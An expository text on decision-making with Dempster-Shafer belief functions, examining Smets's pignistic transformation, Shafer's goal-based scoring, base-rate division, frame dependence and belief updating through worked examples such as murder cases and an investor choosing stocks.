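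Peter Williams, one of those who proposed the equal division in 1982, had already interpreted beliefs as one-sided betting rates in a review of Shafer's book. On this reading, the agent in the original murder case would pay up to €80 for a €100 bet on a male killer, because the belief is 0.8, but would not sell the bet for less than €100, because the plausibility is 1. Shafer regards this as a different theory from his own and credits Walley with developing it furthest. In this theory, an agent compares evidence with a situation that has a set of possible probability functions, rather than with a coded message as in Shafer's. Denœux and Shenoy suggest that Jaffray may have relied on the credal-set reading in 1989 because its conflict with Dempster's rule was not yet well understood. They credit Shafer, as well as Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, with clarifying the conflict in the early 1990s.

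Lower and upper expected utility still have a meaning for someone who rejects the credal-set reading. In the coded-message interpretation, the lower value is the average over codes of the worst result that each code's message allows. Denœux gives maximality a similar interpretation. If one agent buys f2 and another buys f4, the first can expect to do better even if every ambiguity resolves in favour of the second. E-admissibility is harder to interpret this way because it requires a single probability function that makes the act best. Someone who does not regard the members of the credal set as candidate opinions needs another reason to care whether such a function exists.

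### Scoring acts by goals

Shafer's own decision theory drops the assumption that the agent has utilities. The utility of an outcome depends on what happens afterwards. In Denœux's example, someone who sets a utility on owning a new car has implicitly judged how likely they are to keep their driving licence and stay healthy enough to drive. This matters because Shafer thinks people construct their values rather than report settled ones, and nothing then ensures that the utilities they construct for a coarse description of the outcomes will agree with those for a more detailed one. He calls this the problem of small worlds, after Savage's term for the simplified descriptions in which people frame their decisions.

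A goal avoids the problem because the agent decides to value it whatever else happens. Shafer regards *Goals and plans* (2007), by David Krantz and Howard Kunreuther, as a persuasive version of the same approach, developed without belief functions. To explain why people insure against minor losses but underinsure against catastrophes, Krantz and Kunreuther point to the many goals that insurance can serve.

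In Shafer's theory, a goal is a set of ways that things could turn out. The simplest score for an act is the number of goals it ensures minus the number it rules out. If the goals G₁, G₂ and so on have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the evidence about the results of act f is a belief function, then

Expected weight ensured = Σ wᵢ × Bel(Gᵢ)

Expected weight ruled out = Σ wᵢ × Bel(not Gᵢ) = Σ wᵢ × [1 − Pl(Gᵢ)]

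Subtracting the second line from the first, and dropping the total weight Σ wᵢ because it is the same for every act, gives

Score(f) = Σ wᵢ × [Bel(Gᵢ) + Pl(Gᵢ)], over all goals

Denœux applies the formula to a classifier that has to name a set of classes for an object. There are three possible classes, and the evidence has mass 0.6 on {1, 2}, 0.2 on {2, 3} and 0.2 on {1, 2, 3}. The main goal, with weight 2, is to name a set that contains the true class. Two further goals, each with weight 1, are to do so with at most two classes and to do so with only one. Naming {1, 2} cannot meet the last goal, but it meets the other two, which have total weight 3, if the true class is 1 or 2. That event has belief 0.6 and plausibility 1, so the score is 3 × (0.6 + 1) = 4.8. The table below compares four of the seven possible answers, with their expected weights under the pignistic probability in the last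 column.

| Classes named | Weight ensured | Weight ruled out | Score | Pignistic expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.87 |
| {1, 2} | 1.8 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.50 |
| {2, 3} | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 | 1.90 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.00 |

Both methods choose {1, 2}, but Shafer's score ranks {2} above {2, 3}, while the pignistic rule ranks it below. Shafer's score depends on the midpoint between belief and plausibility, which is 0.5 for class 2. The pignistic probability of class 2 is about 0.47 because it also depends on how many classes share each mass.

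When all the mass lies on single possibilities, belief equals plausibility and the score is twice the expected weight of the goals achieved, so the ranking matches that of ordinary expected utility. Otherwise, a goal that the evidence leaves completely open counts as half achieved. For goals nested inside one another, as here, this gives the same ranking as a constant pessimism index of 0.5. The index is 0.5 because the score gives equal importance to ensuring a goal and to ruling one out. Someone who feared failure more than they valued success could reasonably weight the two differently.

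To avoid that judgement, Denœux suggests ranking one act above another only if the first ensures at least as much and rules out no more. In the example, {1, 2} is then better than {2, 3}, but this rule doesn't rank {1, 2} against {2} or against all three classes. Whoever is classifying would have to decide how much precision to give up for a better chance of being right, a trade-off that the single score had fixed. Denœux and Shenoy find Shafer's approach intriguing but think it needs much more development before people can use it in practice.

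## Does expected utility force the equal split?

In his list of publications, Smets describes his 2005 paper on decisions as "proving the pignistic transformation is compulsory". If he is right, anyone who accepts expected utility has to divide each focal set's mass equally among its elements before betting.

His case rests on linearity, his requirement about mixtures of belief functions. In the 1990 paper he derives the equal split from linearity and some further axioms, and in the 2005 paper he tries to derive linearity itself from expected utility.

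### A random device chooses between two states of belief

Suppose an agent knows that box 1 holds a red ball and that box 2 holds a ball that is either red or green, but has no evidence about which. The agent therefore puts all its mass on {red} for box 1 and on {red, green} for box 2. A fair coin will pick one of the boxes, and the agent can bet on the colour of the ball inside. What should the agent believe about that colour before the coin lands?

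Smets derives the answer from four conditions. The combined belief in a proposition must depend only on the two separate beliefs in it. It must change continuously with them and rise if either rises. If the two beliefs are equal, the combined belief must equal them.

He then imagines four states of belief and a device that chooses between two pairs of states, then independently chooses a state within that pair. Each time, it picks the first option with chance α. One could pair state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, or pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Either way, state 1 comes up with chance α², states 2 and 3 with chance α(1 − α) each, and state 4 with chance (1 − α)². The agent's beliefs must therefore be the same under both arrangements. The only averages that meet this condition are those that rescale the two beliefs, take a weighted average and undo the rescaling. Ordinary and root-mean-square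 averages both work this way.

Probability theory narrows the choice to the ordinary average. When both belief functions are probabilities, the probability of a proposition before the toss has to be the average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by their chances. Hence

Bel₁₂(A) = α × Bel₁(A) + (1 − α) × Bel₂(A)

Masses mix in the same way, so before the toss the agent in the box example has mass 0.5 on {red} and 0.5 on {red, green}.

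### From mixtures to the equal division

The agent now has two ways to get betting probabilities. It can convert the belief function for each box and average the results, or it can mix the belief functions and convert the mixture. Linearity is the requirement that the two agree. If T stands for the conversion, this means that

T(α m₁ + (1 − α) m₂) = α T(m₁) + (1 − α) T(m₂)

This is a powerful condition because every mass function is a mixture of mass functions that each have a single focal set. In the first murder case, the mixture is 0.8 of "all the mass on {Peter, John}" and 0.2 of "all the mass on the three suspects". A linear conversion therefore gives

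P(Peter) = 0.8 × (Peter's share of {Peter, John}) + 0.2 × (Peter's share of all three)

The remaining axioms determine the shares:

- The probabilities add up to 1.
- An impossible proposition gets probability 0. If all the mass is on {Peter, John}, Mary cannot be the killer and gets nothing.
- A belief function that is already a probability function stays as it is.
- Anonymity: if the agent's beliefs about two possibilities trade places, the probabilities trade places too.

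When all the mass is on {Peter, John}, exchanging the two men does not change the mass function, so anonymity gives each a probability of 1/2. Likewise, each of the three suspects gets 1/3 when all the mass is on the whole frame. Peter's probability is then 0.8/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.467, which matches the pignistic formula. The axiom about existing probability functions adds nothing to this last step, since mass on a single possibility can only be assigned to that possibility.

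Smets's own proof is longer because he wanted it to cover other measures of belief. Linearity makes the probability of x a weighted sum of the beliefs in all the propositions. Anonymity makes each weight depend only on how many possibilities the proposition contains and whether x is one of them, and the other axioms determine the weights' values.

The argument treats the 0.8 and the 0.2 as if a random device had chosen between two states of belief. That is natural in Shafer's coded-message interpretation, where chance picks the code. Smets doesn't regard masses as chances, so he needs a reason why someone who got these masses from a witness should bet like someone who got them from a device. His axioms provide one by making the betting probabilities depend on the belief function alone, whatever its origin. This is a substantial assumption, because it also means that what the agent knows can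 affect a bet only through the belief function.

### Does expected utility imply linearity?

When the chances are known, a short argument connects expected utility to linearity. Let EU₁(f) and EU₂(f) be the expected utilities of an act f if the device chooses the first or the second state of belief, respectively. Before the device operates, f is worth α × EU₁(f) + (1 − α) × EU₂(f). The agent could also mix its beliefs, convert the mixture to probabilities and calculate the expected utility of f from those. Both calculations give the value of the same act in the same situation, so they should agree. If they agree for every act, they agree for a bet that pays 1 if x is true and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of that bet is the probability of x, so the conversion must be linear.

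Smets (2005) concludes that linearity is not an ad hoc requirement. Denœux and Shenoy find his derivation "quite technical and not very compelling", but they don't identify a faulty step. Their more general complaint is that Dempster's rule should be integral to any decision theory for belief functions but isn't integral to Smets's. Mixing masses is indeed a different operation from Dempster's rule.

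In the box example, though, Dempster's rule leads to the same mixture. The coin gives mass 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and the agent knows that heads means a red ball. Combining these two pieces of evidence gives 0.5 to "heads and red" and 0.5 to "tails and either colour". If the agent ignores the coin, the masses are 0.5 on {red} and 0.5 on {red, green}. Denœux and Shenoy accept that a suitable model can produce mixtures through Dempster's rule, so their complaint does little to weaken the argument when the device has known chances.

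A more serious objection is that expected utility requires a probability function but doesn't determine how an agent should get one. An agent could always mix its beliefs first, convert the result to a probability function only when it has to bet, and maximize expected utility every time. To fault this agent, someone has to show that a non-linear conversion does some harm.

The plausibility transformation, which makes each possibility's probability proportional to its plausibility, is a good test. Like the pignistic rule, it gives red a probability of 1 for box 1 and 1/2 for box 2. After mixing, red has plausibility 1 and green has plausibility 0.5, so the probability of red is 1 / 1.5, or 2/3.

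| Conversion | Probability of red: convert, then mix | Probability of red: mix, then convert |
|---|---|---|
| Pignistic | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Plausibility | 0.75 | 0.67 |

This disagreement can cost the agent money. Before the toss, an agent who uses the plausibility transformation will sell for €66.67 a ticket that pays €100 if the ball is red. After the toss, it will buy the ticket back for €100 if the coin landed heads and €50 if it landed tails. It loses €33.33 on heads and gains €16.67 on tails. If the agent also accepts a fair €25 bet on heads, it loses €8.33 either way.

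An agent who bets only once avoids this loss, but may still give heads the wrong probability. Suppose the agent lists the possibilities as "heads and red", "tails and red" and "tails and green". Each has plausibility 0.5, so the plausibility transformation gives each a probability of 1/3, and the agent bets on heads at 1/3 although it knows that the coin is fair. The pignistic rule gives heads 0.5 and each of the two tails possibilities 0.25. The plausibility transformation has advantages when evidence is combined by Dempster's rule, but an agent who wants its bets to match known chances has good reason to prefer a linear conversion.

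Even so, the mixture test doesn't show that the agent needs a probability function. Jaffray's independence axiom also concerns mixtures, and it allows any utility for a set of outcomes. For an agent with a constant pessimism index of 0.7 and utility equal to money, a €100 bet on red is worth €100 with box 1 and €30 with box 2, for an average of €65. Applying the index to the mixed masses also gives €65 (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30). The agent passes the test, but its prices don't come from any single probability function, as with the bets for and against Peter's guilt.

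Denœux describes a family of such rules, due to Ronald Yager. They weight the payoffs in each focal set by rank, from best to worst. The weights are as even as possible for a chosen degree of optimism between 0 and 1. At 0.5 they are equal, and the result is the pignistic expected utility. For the investor's stock f2, the value is 36.0 at an optimism of 0.2, 43.8 at 0.5 and 48.6 at 0.7. The rules all take averages weighted by mass, so they treat mixtures consistently. To exclude the other rules in the family, Smets has to rely on his separate premise that coherent bets require a probability function.

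### Dividing the mass by base rates

Without the other axioms, that premise and linearity do not make the pignistic transformation the only possible conversion, although Denœux's review and his paper with Shenoy both report that they do. Any rule that divides the mass on each set in fixed proportions is linear, even if the proportions are unequal.

One such rule gives each possibility x a positive base rate a(x), with the base rates adding up to 1, and divides each mass in proportion to them:

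P(x) = Σ m(A) × a(x) / a(A), over all focal sets A that contain x

Here a(A) is the sum of the base rates of the members of A. If the base rates in the murder case are 0.5 for Peter and 0.25 each for John and Mary, the division is as follows.

| Suspect | Base rate | From the 0.8 | From the 0.2 | Total | BetP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.467 |
| John | 0.25 | 0.267 | 0.05 | 0.317 | 0.467 |
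| Mary | 0.25 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.067 |

The rule is linear because the proportions don't depend on the masses. Its probabilities add up to 1, it gives impossible propositions probability 0, and it leaves a belief function unchanged if it is already a probability function. It violates only anonymity, since it gives Peter twice John's share of a mass that doesn't distinguish between them. A much sillier rule, which gives each mass to whichever member comes first in the alphabet, also violates only anonymity, and it would give John a probability of 1.

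Some people do divide mass by base rates in practice. Subjective logic, a form of probabilistic logic associated with Audun Jøsang, represents an opinion about a proposition by a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a. The probability for the proposition is

P = b + a × u

The uncertainty u is the mass that a belief function would leave on "true or false". With a base rate of 1/2, the formula gives the pignistic probability.

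For repeated trials, the base rate really is part of a Bayesian prior. Subjective logic usually converts r successes and s failures into a belief of r / (r + s + 2), a disbelief of s / (r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2). The probability of success on the next trial is then

(r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

A Bayesian with a Beta(2a, 2(1 − a)) prior over the chance of success would make this prediction. The prior is uniform when a is 1/2. After three successes and one failure, the predicted chance of success is 0.67 with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.80 with a base rate of 0.9.

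With testimony, a base rate can behave quite differently from a prior. In Smets's example of a witness who is reliable with probability 0.7 and reports that the killer is male, suppose the base rate of male killers is only 0.1. Dividing the uncommitted 0.3 by base rates gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.1 would also ask how likely the report was. If an unreliable witness would have said "male" in any case, the probability that the killer is male is

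0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.27

The Bayesian's figure is lower because such a surprising report is more likely to have come from an unreliable witness. Dempster's rule also gives 0.27 if the agent treats the base rates as separate evidence and combines them with the testimony. Dividing by base rates uses the prior only where the evidence leaves the question open, so the prior never lowers the agent's trust in the evidence.

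### Anonymity and the principle of indifference

Anonymity therefore makes the shares equal. If it only restates the principle of insufficient reason, also called the principle of indifference, Smets has assumed much of what he set out to justify.

His defenders can answer that a rational agent's bets should depend on its evidence. If the belief function records all the evidence, an agent who gives Peter more of the 0.8 than John favours Peter for no reason. If the agent has a reason, such as a base rate, they would say the agent should include it in the belief function, where it will reduce the mass left on {Peter, John}.

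They can add that treating possibilities alike is a weaker requirement than giving them equal probabilities. Denœux describes axioms for choice under complete ignorance by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, one of which requires that relabelling the acts and states not affect which acts are best. Together, the axioms make the choice depend only on each act's worst and best outcomes. With no evidence about the suspects, an agent with a pessimism index of 0.7 would pay €30 for a €100 bet on Peter and €30 for one on John. That agent treats the two men alike without dividing any mass between them, so symmetry produces an equal division only if the agent must also have a probability function.

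Critics can reply that Smets's axiom requires more than indifference to labels. Calling Peter "suspect 1" should not change anyone's bets. Base-rate division meets this requirement, because Peter keeps his base rate under the new name. Smets's axiom requires that if the agent's beliefs about Peter and John are swapped, the bets are swapped too, even though the men themselves are unchanged. That is reasonable only if nothing outside the belief function is relevant to the bet. Smets assumes this when he postulates, before listing the axioms for the conversion, that the conversion depends on the number of possibilities, "not on the nature of its atoms" (the individual possibilities).

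The witness example makes this assumption hard to accept. Smets keeps population figures out of the belief that the killer is male, so the advice to include the base rate in that belief doesn't help. But someone who had to bet, and knew that 90 per cent of killers in similar cases were men, would have reason to use that figure. Splitting the uncommitted 0.3 in proportion to the base rate gives a probability of 0.97 that the killer is male, while splitting it equally gives 0.85.

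Smets also can't justify the equal division by his principle of minimal commitment, under which beliefs should give no set more support than the evidence justifies. Suppose an agent adopts someone else's opinions about a, b and c, but knows only that the other person's belief is 0.3 in {a} and 0.5 in {b, c}. Under the principle, the agent puts 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b, c} and the remaining 0.2 on {a, b, c}. It doesn't divide the 0.5, because nothing it knows supports b or c separately. To bet, it has to divide both the 0.5 and the 0.2, and the resulting probabilities are about 0.37 for a and 0.32 each for b and c. The evidence is no more specific than before, so dividing the masses equally needs another justification.

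The critics seem to be right about the case in which all the mass is on one set, where anonymity and the demand for a probability function together amount to the ordinary principle of indifference. But the derivation also uses linearity to extend the result from one set to every belief function. Anyone who accepts linearity and would bet at equal odds when all the mass is on a single set must therefore divide the mass on every focal set equally. Without the commitment to equal odds in that case, expected utility and linearity allow the masses to be divided in other proportions.

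## Does the answer depend on how the possibilities are listed?

The pignistic transformation divides each mass equally among the possibilities in its set, so the result depends on how many possibilities are listed. If a mass lies on three possibilities, each gets a third of it. If someone then refines the list by splitting one of the three into two cases, those two cases together get half. The pignistic probability of that possibility rises, although the agent has learned nothing new. In general, a possibility split into k cases gets k / (|A| + k − 1) of the mass on a set A that contains it, where |A| is the number of members before the split.

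Zhou and Feng point out in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors* that making the list of possibilities coarser or finer can change a proposition's pignistic probability but not its belief. For the investor, state 1 has belief 0.4 and plausibility 0.9 no matter how many cases it contains.

### Life on Mars

Denœux illustrates the problem with the four stocks and an investor who has no evidence about the three economic scenarios. The investor gives each state equal weight and buys f4. Denœux then splits state 1 into "scenario 1 occurs and there is life on Mars" and "scenario 1 occurs and there is no life on Mars". Life on Mars doesn't affect what the stocks pay, so the only change is that each stock's payoff in state 1 counts twice in its average. The new average for f4 is (22 + 22 + 76 + 25) / 4 = 36.25.

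| Stock | Average over three states | Average over four states |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| f2 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| f3 | 33.7 | 26.25 |
| f4 | 41 | 36.25 |

The investor now buys f2, which pays 49 in state 1, where f4 pays only 22. Denœux adds that if the investor learned that there was no life on Mars, they would delete one of the four states, which is half of state 1, and go back to f4. If they learned that there was life on Mars, they would delete the other half and also go back to f4. The investor therefore buys f2 while knowing that either answer would make them prefer f4.

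The example is persuasive partly because the investor splits only state 1. If the investor also splits states 2 and 3 by whether there is life on Mars, every payoff counts twice and the averages return to their original values. A defender of equal division could therefore insist on splitting every state by the same questions, but some questions arise in only one state. For example, if state 1 is a boom, the investor can ask which of two industries will lead it, and that question may not apply in a recession.

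In the example, equal division violates one of Arrow and Hurwicz's four conditions for choice under complete ignorance, which is that deleting a duplicate state must not change which acts are best. A state is a duplicate if every available act has the same outcome in it as in some other state. Equal division meets the other three conditions, which concern relabelling, dominance and the removal of acts from the menu. A rule that depends only on each act's worst and best outcomes meets all four. Under such a rule with a pessimism index of 0.5, f4 is worth 49 and is the best stock on both lists.

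The condition has the same drawback as Jaffray's neutrality. Under both, with 1,000 suspects and no evidence, a bet on 999 of them is no better than a bet on the remaining one. When only those two bets are available, 998 of the 999 states in which the first bet wins are duplicates, and deleting them leaves one winning state for each bet. The Mars example is therefore a strong objection to counting arbitrary distinctions, but it doesn't show that counting is always a mistake.

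### When there is some evidence

Evidence limits how much the list can matter. With the investor's original masses, the 0.4 on state 1 and the 0.1 on state 3 stay where they are however finely anyone splits those states. Only the 0.2 on {1, 2} and the 0.3 on all three states can move. If n(x) is the number of cases into which state x is split, and n(A) is the total number of cases in the set A, the pignistic probability of x on the longer list is

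BetP(x) = Σ m(A) × n(x) / n(A), over all focal sets A that contain x

Suppose the investor splits state 1 into 20 cases and state 3 into 400, and leaves state 2 whole. State 1 then gets 20/21 of the 0.2 and 20/421 of the 0.3, and the three probabilities are

State 1: 0.4 + 0.2 × 20/21 + 0.3 × 20/421 = 0.605

State 2: 0.2 × 1/21 + 0.3 × 1/421 = 0.010

State 3: 0.1 + 0.3 × 400/421 = 0.385

The table compares the stocks' pignistic expected utilities under this and three other lists.

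| Cases of states 1, 2 and 3 | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 31.8 | 43.8 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| 2, 1, 1 (life on Mars) | 32.9 | 43.8 | 16.5 | 30.2 |
| 20, 1, 400 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| 20, 400, 1 | 29.9 | 54.3 | 47.4 | 48.0 |

The third list changes the choice from f2 to f1, although the evidence and the payoffs are the same. But no list with fewer than 199 states puts f1 first, so an investor with this evidence can be fairly confident in f2. The order of the other stocks changes more easily. If f2 were not for sale, the question about Mars alone would change the choice from f4 to f1.

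### Wilson's theorem

Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, notes that the choice of frame is often largely arbitrary, so he considers every refinement of the frame. He proves that, across these refinements, an act's pignistic expected utility ranges between its lower and upper expected utilities.

One can raise the value of f2 by splitting state 2, where f2 pays most, into far more cases than state 1, and state 1 into far more than state 3. Nearly all the mass on each focal set then goes to the member where f2 pays most. The list with 20, 400 and 1 cases gives f2 a value of 54.3, close to its upper limit of 54.8. Reversing the order gives the list with 20, 1 and 400 cases, where f2 is worth 31.1, close to its lower limit of 30.2. More extreme lists bring the value as close to either limit as one likes. With no evidence at all, f2 could be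 worth almost anything between 2 and 70.

Smets accepted the result and restated it in terms of probabilities, saying that the pignistic probability functions for all possible betting frames together make up the credal set. Strictly, a finite list can only approach the credal set's extreme members, because every case in a focal set receives some of that focal set's mass. For the investor, considering all refinements gives the same result as maximality, since f1 and f2 are each best on some list, while f3 and f4 never are.

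By the theorem, the choice of frame can move an act's value under the pignistic rule across the same range as the choice of pessimism index does under Jaffray's and Strat's rules. This undermines one of the pignistic rule's attractions. Denœux observes that, unlike the other two, it appears to have no parameter to set, which may explain much of its appeal in applications. An agent who uses a ready-made list of possibilities may not notice that they are making a judgement, which would be clear to them if they were setting an index.

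Choosing a frame still has a different effect from choosing a pessimism index. With no evidence about Peter, an agent with an index of 0.7 would pay only €30 for a €100 bet on his guilt, and the same for one on his innocence. Smets's agent would pay €50 for each bet if the list is {Peter, someone else}. If "someone else" is split into nine named suspects, the price falls to €10 for the bet on guilt and rises to €90 for the bet on innocence. Every list yields a probability function, so the two prices always add up to €100, and no list can make the agent cautious about both bets.

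The frame therefore works like a set of base rates. The formula for a refined list is the same as the formula for dividing masses in proportion to base rates, where the base rate of x is n(x) divided by the total number of cases. On the list with 20, 1 and 400 cases, the investor in effect assumes base rates of about 5 per cent, 0.2 per cent and 95 per cent. Someone who objects to dividing a mass unequally can still produce the same unequal shares by dividing it equally on a longer list.

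### The betting frame

Smets replies that the agent must fix the betting frame before converting, and that the decision determines the frame. The frame consists of the possibilities on which the agent can place stakes independently of each other. If the stakes on two possibilities must always be equal, they count as one. No stock pays differently according to whether there is life on Mars, so the two halves of state 1 are duplicates. The investor merges them before converting, which restores the three states, and buys f4.

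The test works well when the decision itself determines the list of possibilities. A bookmaker taking bets on an eight-horse race gives the bettor eight possibilities, and nobody needs to divide a horse's win into winning in the rain and winning in dry weather. In a similar example from Smets, an agent expecting a visitor can buy only one drink and wonders whether the visitor will want coke, wine or beer.

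Even that list depends partly on what the shop stocks. Suppose the shop sells one kind of coke, one wine and twelve beers, and the visitor will want one particular bottle. The agent can stake money on each beer separately, so the frame has 14 items. With no evidence about the visitor's taste, the agent gives beer a probability of 12/14, or about 0.86, instead of 1/3. The agent would get the same number from a randomly chosen warehouse with the same stock, so the number doesn't reflect whatever weak evidence the shop's selection might give about what people in the area drink.

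Which stakes count also matters. If only the bets on offer count, adding a bet can change the frame. Suppose the investor with no evidence can also buy a ticket that pays 1 if scenario 1 occurs and there is life on Mars, and nothing otherwise. The ticket is worth far less than any of the stocks, but it separates the two halves of state 1, so the investor switches from f4 to f2. This violates Arrow and Hurwicz's condition on menus, as Yager's regret rule does. The frame of an agent offered a single bet would also have only two items, winning and losing, which has the same effect as averaging over prizes. If every conceivable bet counts, someone could always propose one about Mars, and the list would have no natural end.

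Smets did not always follow the test. In the urn where half the balls are black, a bet on the next ball depends only on its colour, so the test gives a frame of three colours. In his 1994 paper, Smets calls using that frame "an erroneous strategy" and requires the larger frame that includes the chances, although no stake depends on them. This suggests that the agent needs to know something about how the result is produced, as well as what the bets are.

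The investor's three scenarios are a harder case than the race or the urn because they summarise a continuous range of economic conditions. A mild recession would probably affect the stocks differently from a severe one. If so, Smets's test requires listing them separately, and doing the same for every finer distinction that affects the payoffs. Someone has to decide where to stop splitting, because the decision problem itself doesn't determine it.

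With a continuous quantity, there may be no finer list to use. Suppose a train will cover 100 kilometres in between one and two hours, and nothing else is known. Spreading the mass evenly over the possible times gives a probability of 1/2 that the journey takes less than an hour and a half. Spreading it evenly over the possible speeds, from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour, gives 2/3. Both scales describe the same possibilities, and any bet on the time is also a bet on the speed, so we cannot choose between them by asking which stakes are independent. Denœux calls the choice of betting frame "a critical design issue, which is often overlooked".

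### What a prior changes

A Bayesian who already has a prior doesn't face this problem. Suppose the prior gives each of the three scenarios a probability of 1/3, and life on Mars a probability of 0.1 whatever the scenario. Splitting state 1 gives its two parts probabilities of 1/30 and 9/30, which still add up to 1/3. The stocks pay the same in both parts, so their expected utilities do not change, and the Bayesian still buys f4. News about Mars makes no difference either, because under the prior, life on Mars is independent of the economy.

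However, a Bayesian who knows nothing about the scenarios and gives every item on the list equal probability has a prior of 1/3 for state 1 on the three-state list and 1/2 on the four-state list. These priors lead to different purchases, so the Bayesian also has to choose a list, but does so once and keeps to it. Smets's agent chooses a list for each decision, and so may bet on the same event at different odds on the same day, as the power-plant guard does with C1 and D1.

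That consistency is an advantage, but it doesn't make the original numbers better founded. A prior based on records of past recessions would be better founded, because it wouldn't depend on counting the scenarios. Smets's agent could use the same records to move mass from larger sets to single scenarios, leaving less mass for the list to affect. The two approaches therefore differ most when there is little evidence, which is also when the Bayesian has least reason to prefer one prior to another.

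Zhou and Feng try to remove the dependence on the frame by adding a prior to Smets's theory. They make the betting probability of each possibility proportional to its prior probability times its plausibility. With equal priors, this is the plausibility transformation. In the first murder case, where the plausibilities are 1 for Peter, 1 for John and 0.2 for Mary, equal priors give Peter and John betting probabilities of about 0.455 each and Mary about 0.09.

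When the agent moves to a shorter list, Zhou and Feng adjust the prior so that the betting probabilities stay the same. For the power-plant guard, they first give the three states of circuit D equal probabilities. Once the guard knows that C1 and D1 always occur together, C1 gets a prior of 1/3 instead of 1/2, so the guard bets on both at the same odds. This restores consistency, but only by assuming that the list of D's states is the right one to start from.

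The adjusted prior also depends on the evidence, unlike an ordinary prior. Suppose the agent in the murder case shortens the list to {Peter, someone else}. Both focal sets now cover the whole list, so the plausibilities are equal and the betting probabilities match the prior. To keep Peter at 0.455, the agent has to raise Peter's prior from 1/3 to 0.455. That figure depends on how reliable the witness is, so the agent would have to recalculate the prior whenever new testimony arrived.

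## Converting before or after new evidence

When new evidence arrives, an agent can update the belief function and then convert it to probabilities, or convert it first and then update the probabilities by Bayes's rule. With the pignistic transformation, these two orders can lead to different bets, as they did with the broken circuit. The best-known example is another murder case.

### Peter, Paul and Mary

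*On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (Cobb and Shenoy, 2003) retells a case from Smets and Kennes. A mafia boss, the Godfather, has three assassins, Peter, Paul and Mary, and tosses a fair coin to decide who will kill an informant. He sends Mary if the coin lands heads and one of the men if it lands tails, but nobody else knows how he would choose between the men. After the murder, a district attorney who knows about the coin has to decide whom to charge. The evidence puts mass 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}, so the pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for each man.

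Peter then turns out to have a perfect alibi. In the belief function, the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} moves to Paul, which leaves Paul and Mary with 0.5 each. Bayes's rule instead deletes Peter's 0.25 and rescales the rest, so Mary's probability rises to 0.5 / 0.75, or 2/3.

| | Mary | Peter | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic probability before the alibi | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Update, then convert | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
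| Convert, then update | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

The results differ because the alibi rules out Peter but not Paul, and the two share the focal set {Peter, Paul}. If the attorney updates the belief function first, Paul receives all of that set's mass. If the attorney converts first, Peter receives half of the mass, and the alibi then removes his share. The order makes no difference when the evidence rules out all or none of each focal set. For example, if the attorney learns only that the killer was a man, each man gets probability 1/2 either way.

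### Smets's case for 1/2

Smets acknowledged in the title of a 1993 paper that his model does not update by Bayes's rule. He holds that clearing one suspect, as John's alibi does in the first murder case, gives no reason to trust a witness less. By the same reasoning, Peter's alibi gives no reason to change one's mind about the coin, so Mary's probability stays at 1/2.

Smets could also argue that Peter's 0.25 was only a price for bets. An agent who applies Bayes's rule to that number treats the equal division as a fact about how the Godfather chooses.

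This is a good argument against updating the pignistic probabilities, but it is weaker support for 1/2. Peter could have been the killer only if the coin landed tails, so his innocence may well be evidence for heads. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the Godfather was to choose Peter.

### How the Bayesian answer varies

Let q be the chance that the Godfather would pick Paul after tails. Before the alibi, the probabilities are 1/2 for Mary, q/2 for Paul and (1 − q)/2 for Peter. If the alibi was equally likely to come to light whether Mary or Paul was guilty, then

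P(Mary given the alibi) = (1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1 / (1 + q)

If the Godfather always prefers Peter, q is 0 and the alibi proves that Mary did it. If he would toss another coin, q is 1/2 and Mary's probability is 2/3. If he always prefers Paul, q is 1 and her probability is 1/2. A Bayesian who doesn't know q replaces it with its average value. That average is 1/2 if the Bayesian has no reason to think that the Godfather favours either man, so the answer is again 2/3. To reach Smets's answer of 1/2, a Bayesian would have to be certain in advance that the Godfather would choose Paul over Peter. But Smets's agent would also have stayed at 1/2 if Paul had produced the alibi instead, and to match that answer a Bayesian would have to be certain that the Godfather would choose Peter.

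The answer also depends on how the attorney learned of the alibi. Suppose an insider who knows the killer's identity has decided to clear exactly one innocent man. If Paul is guilty, the insider has to clear Peter. If Mary is guilty, the insider can clear either man and picks Peter with chance r. Then

P(Mary given that the insider clears Peter) = r / (r + q)

If q and r are both 1/2, Mary's probability is 1/2, which agrees with Smets. The insider was going to clear one of the men whoever was guilty, so the news doesn't change her probability. If the insider would rarely choose to clear Peter, her probability can fall far below 1/2. The range from 1/2 to 1 therefore assumes that nobody selected the alibi in this way.

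The insider's choice has the same structure as the three prisoners problem, which *A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 1990) discusses. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names B. Depending on how the jailer chooses when both B and C will die, A's chance of being spared is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, the top of that range. It would also give 1/2 if the jailer had named C, so A's belief in being spared would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he heard. This increase is hard to defend, because A knew beforehand that the jailer would name someone.

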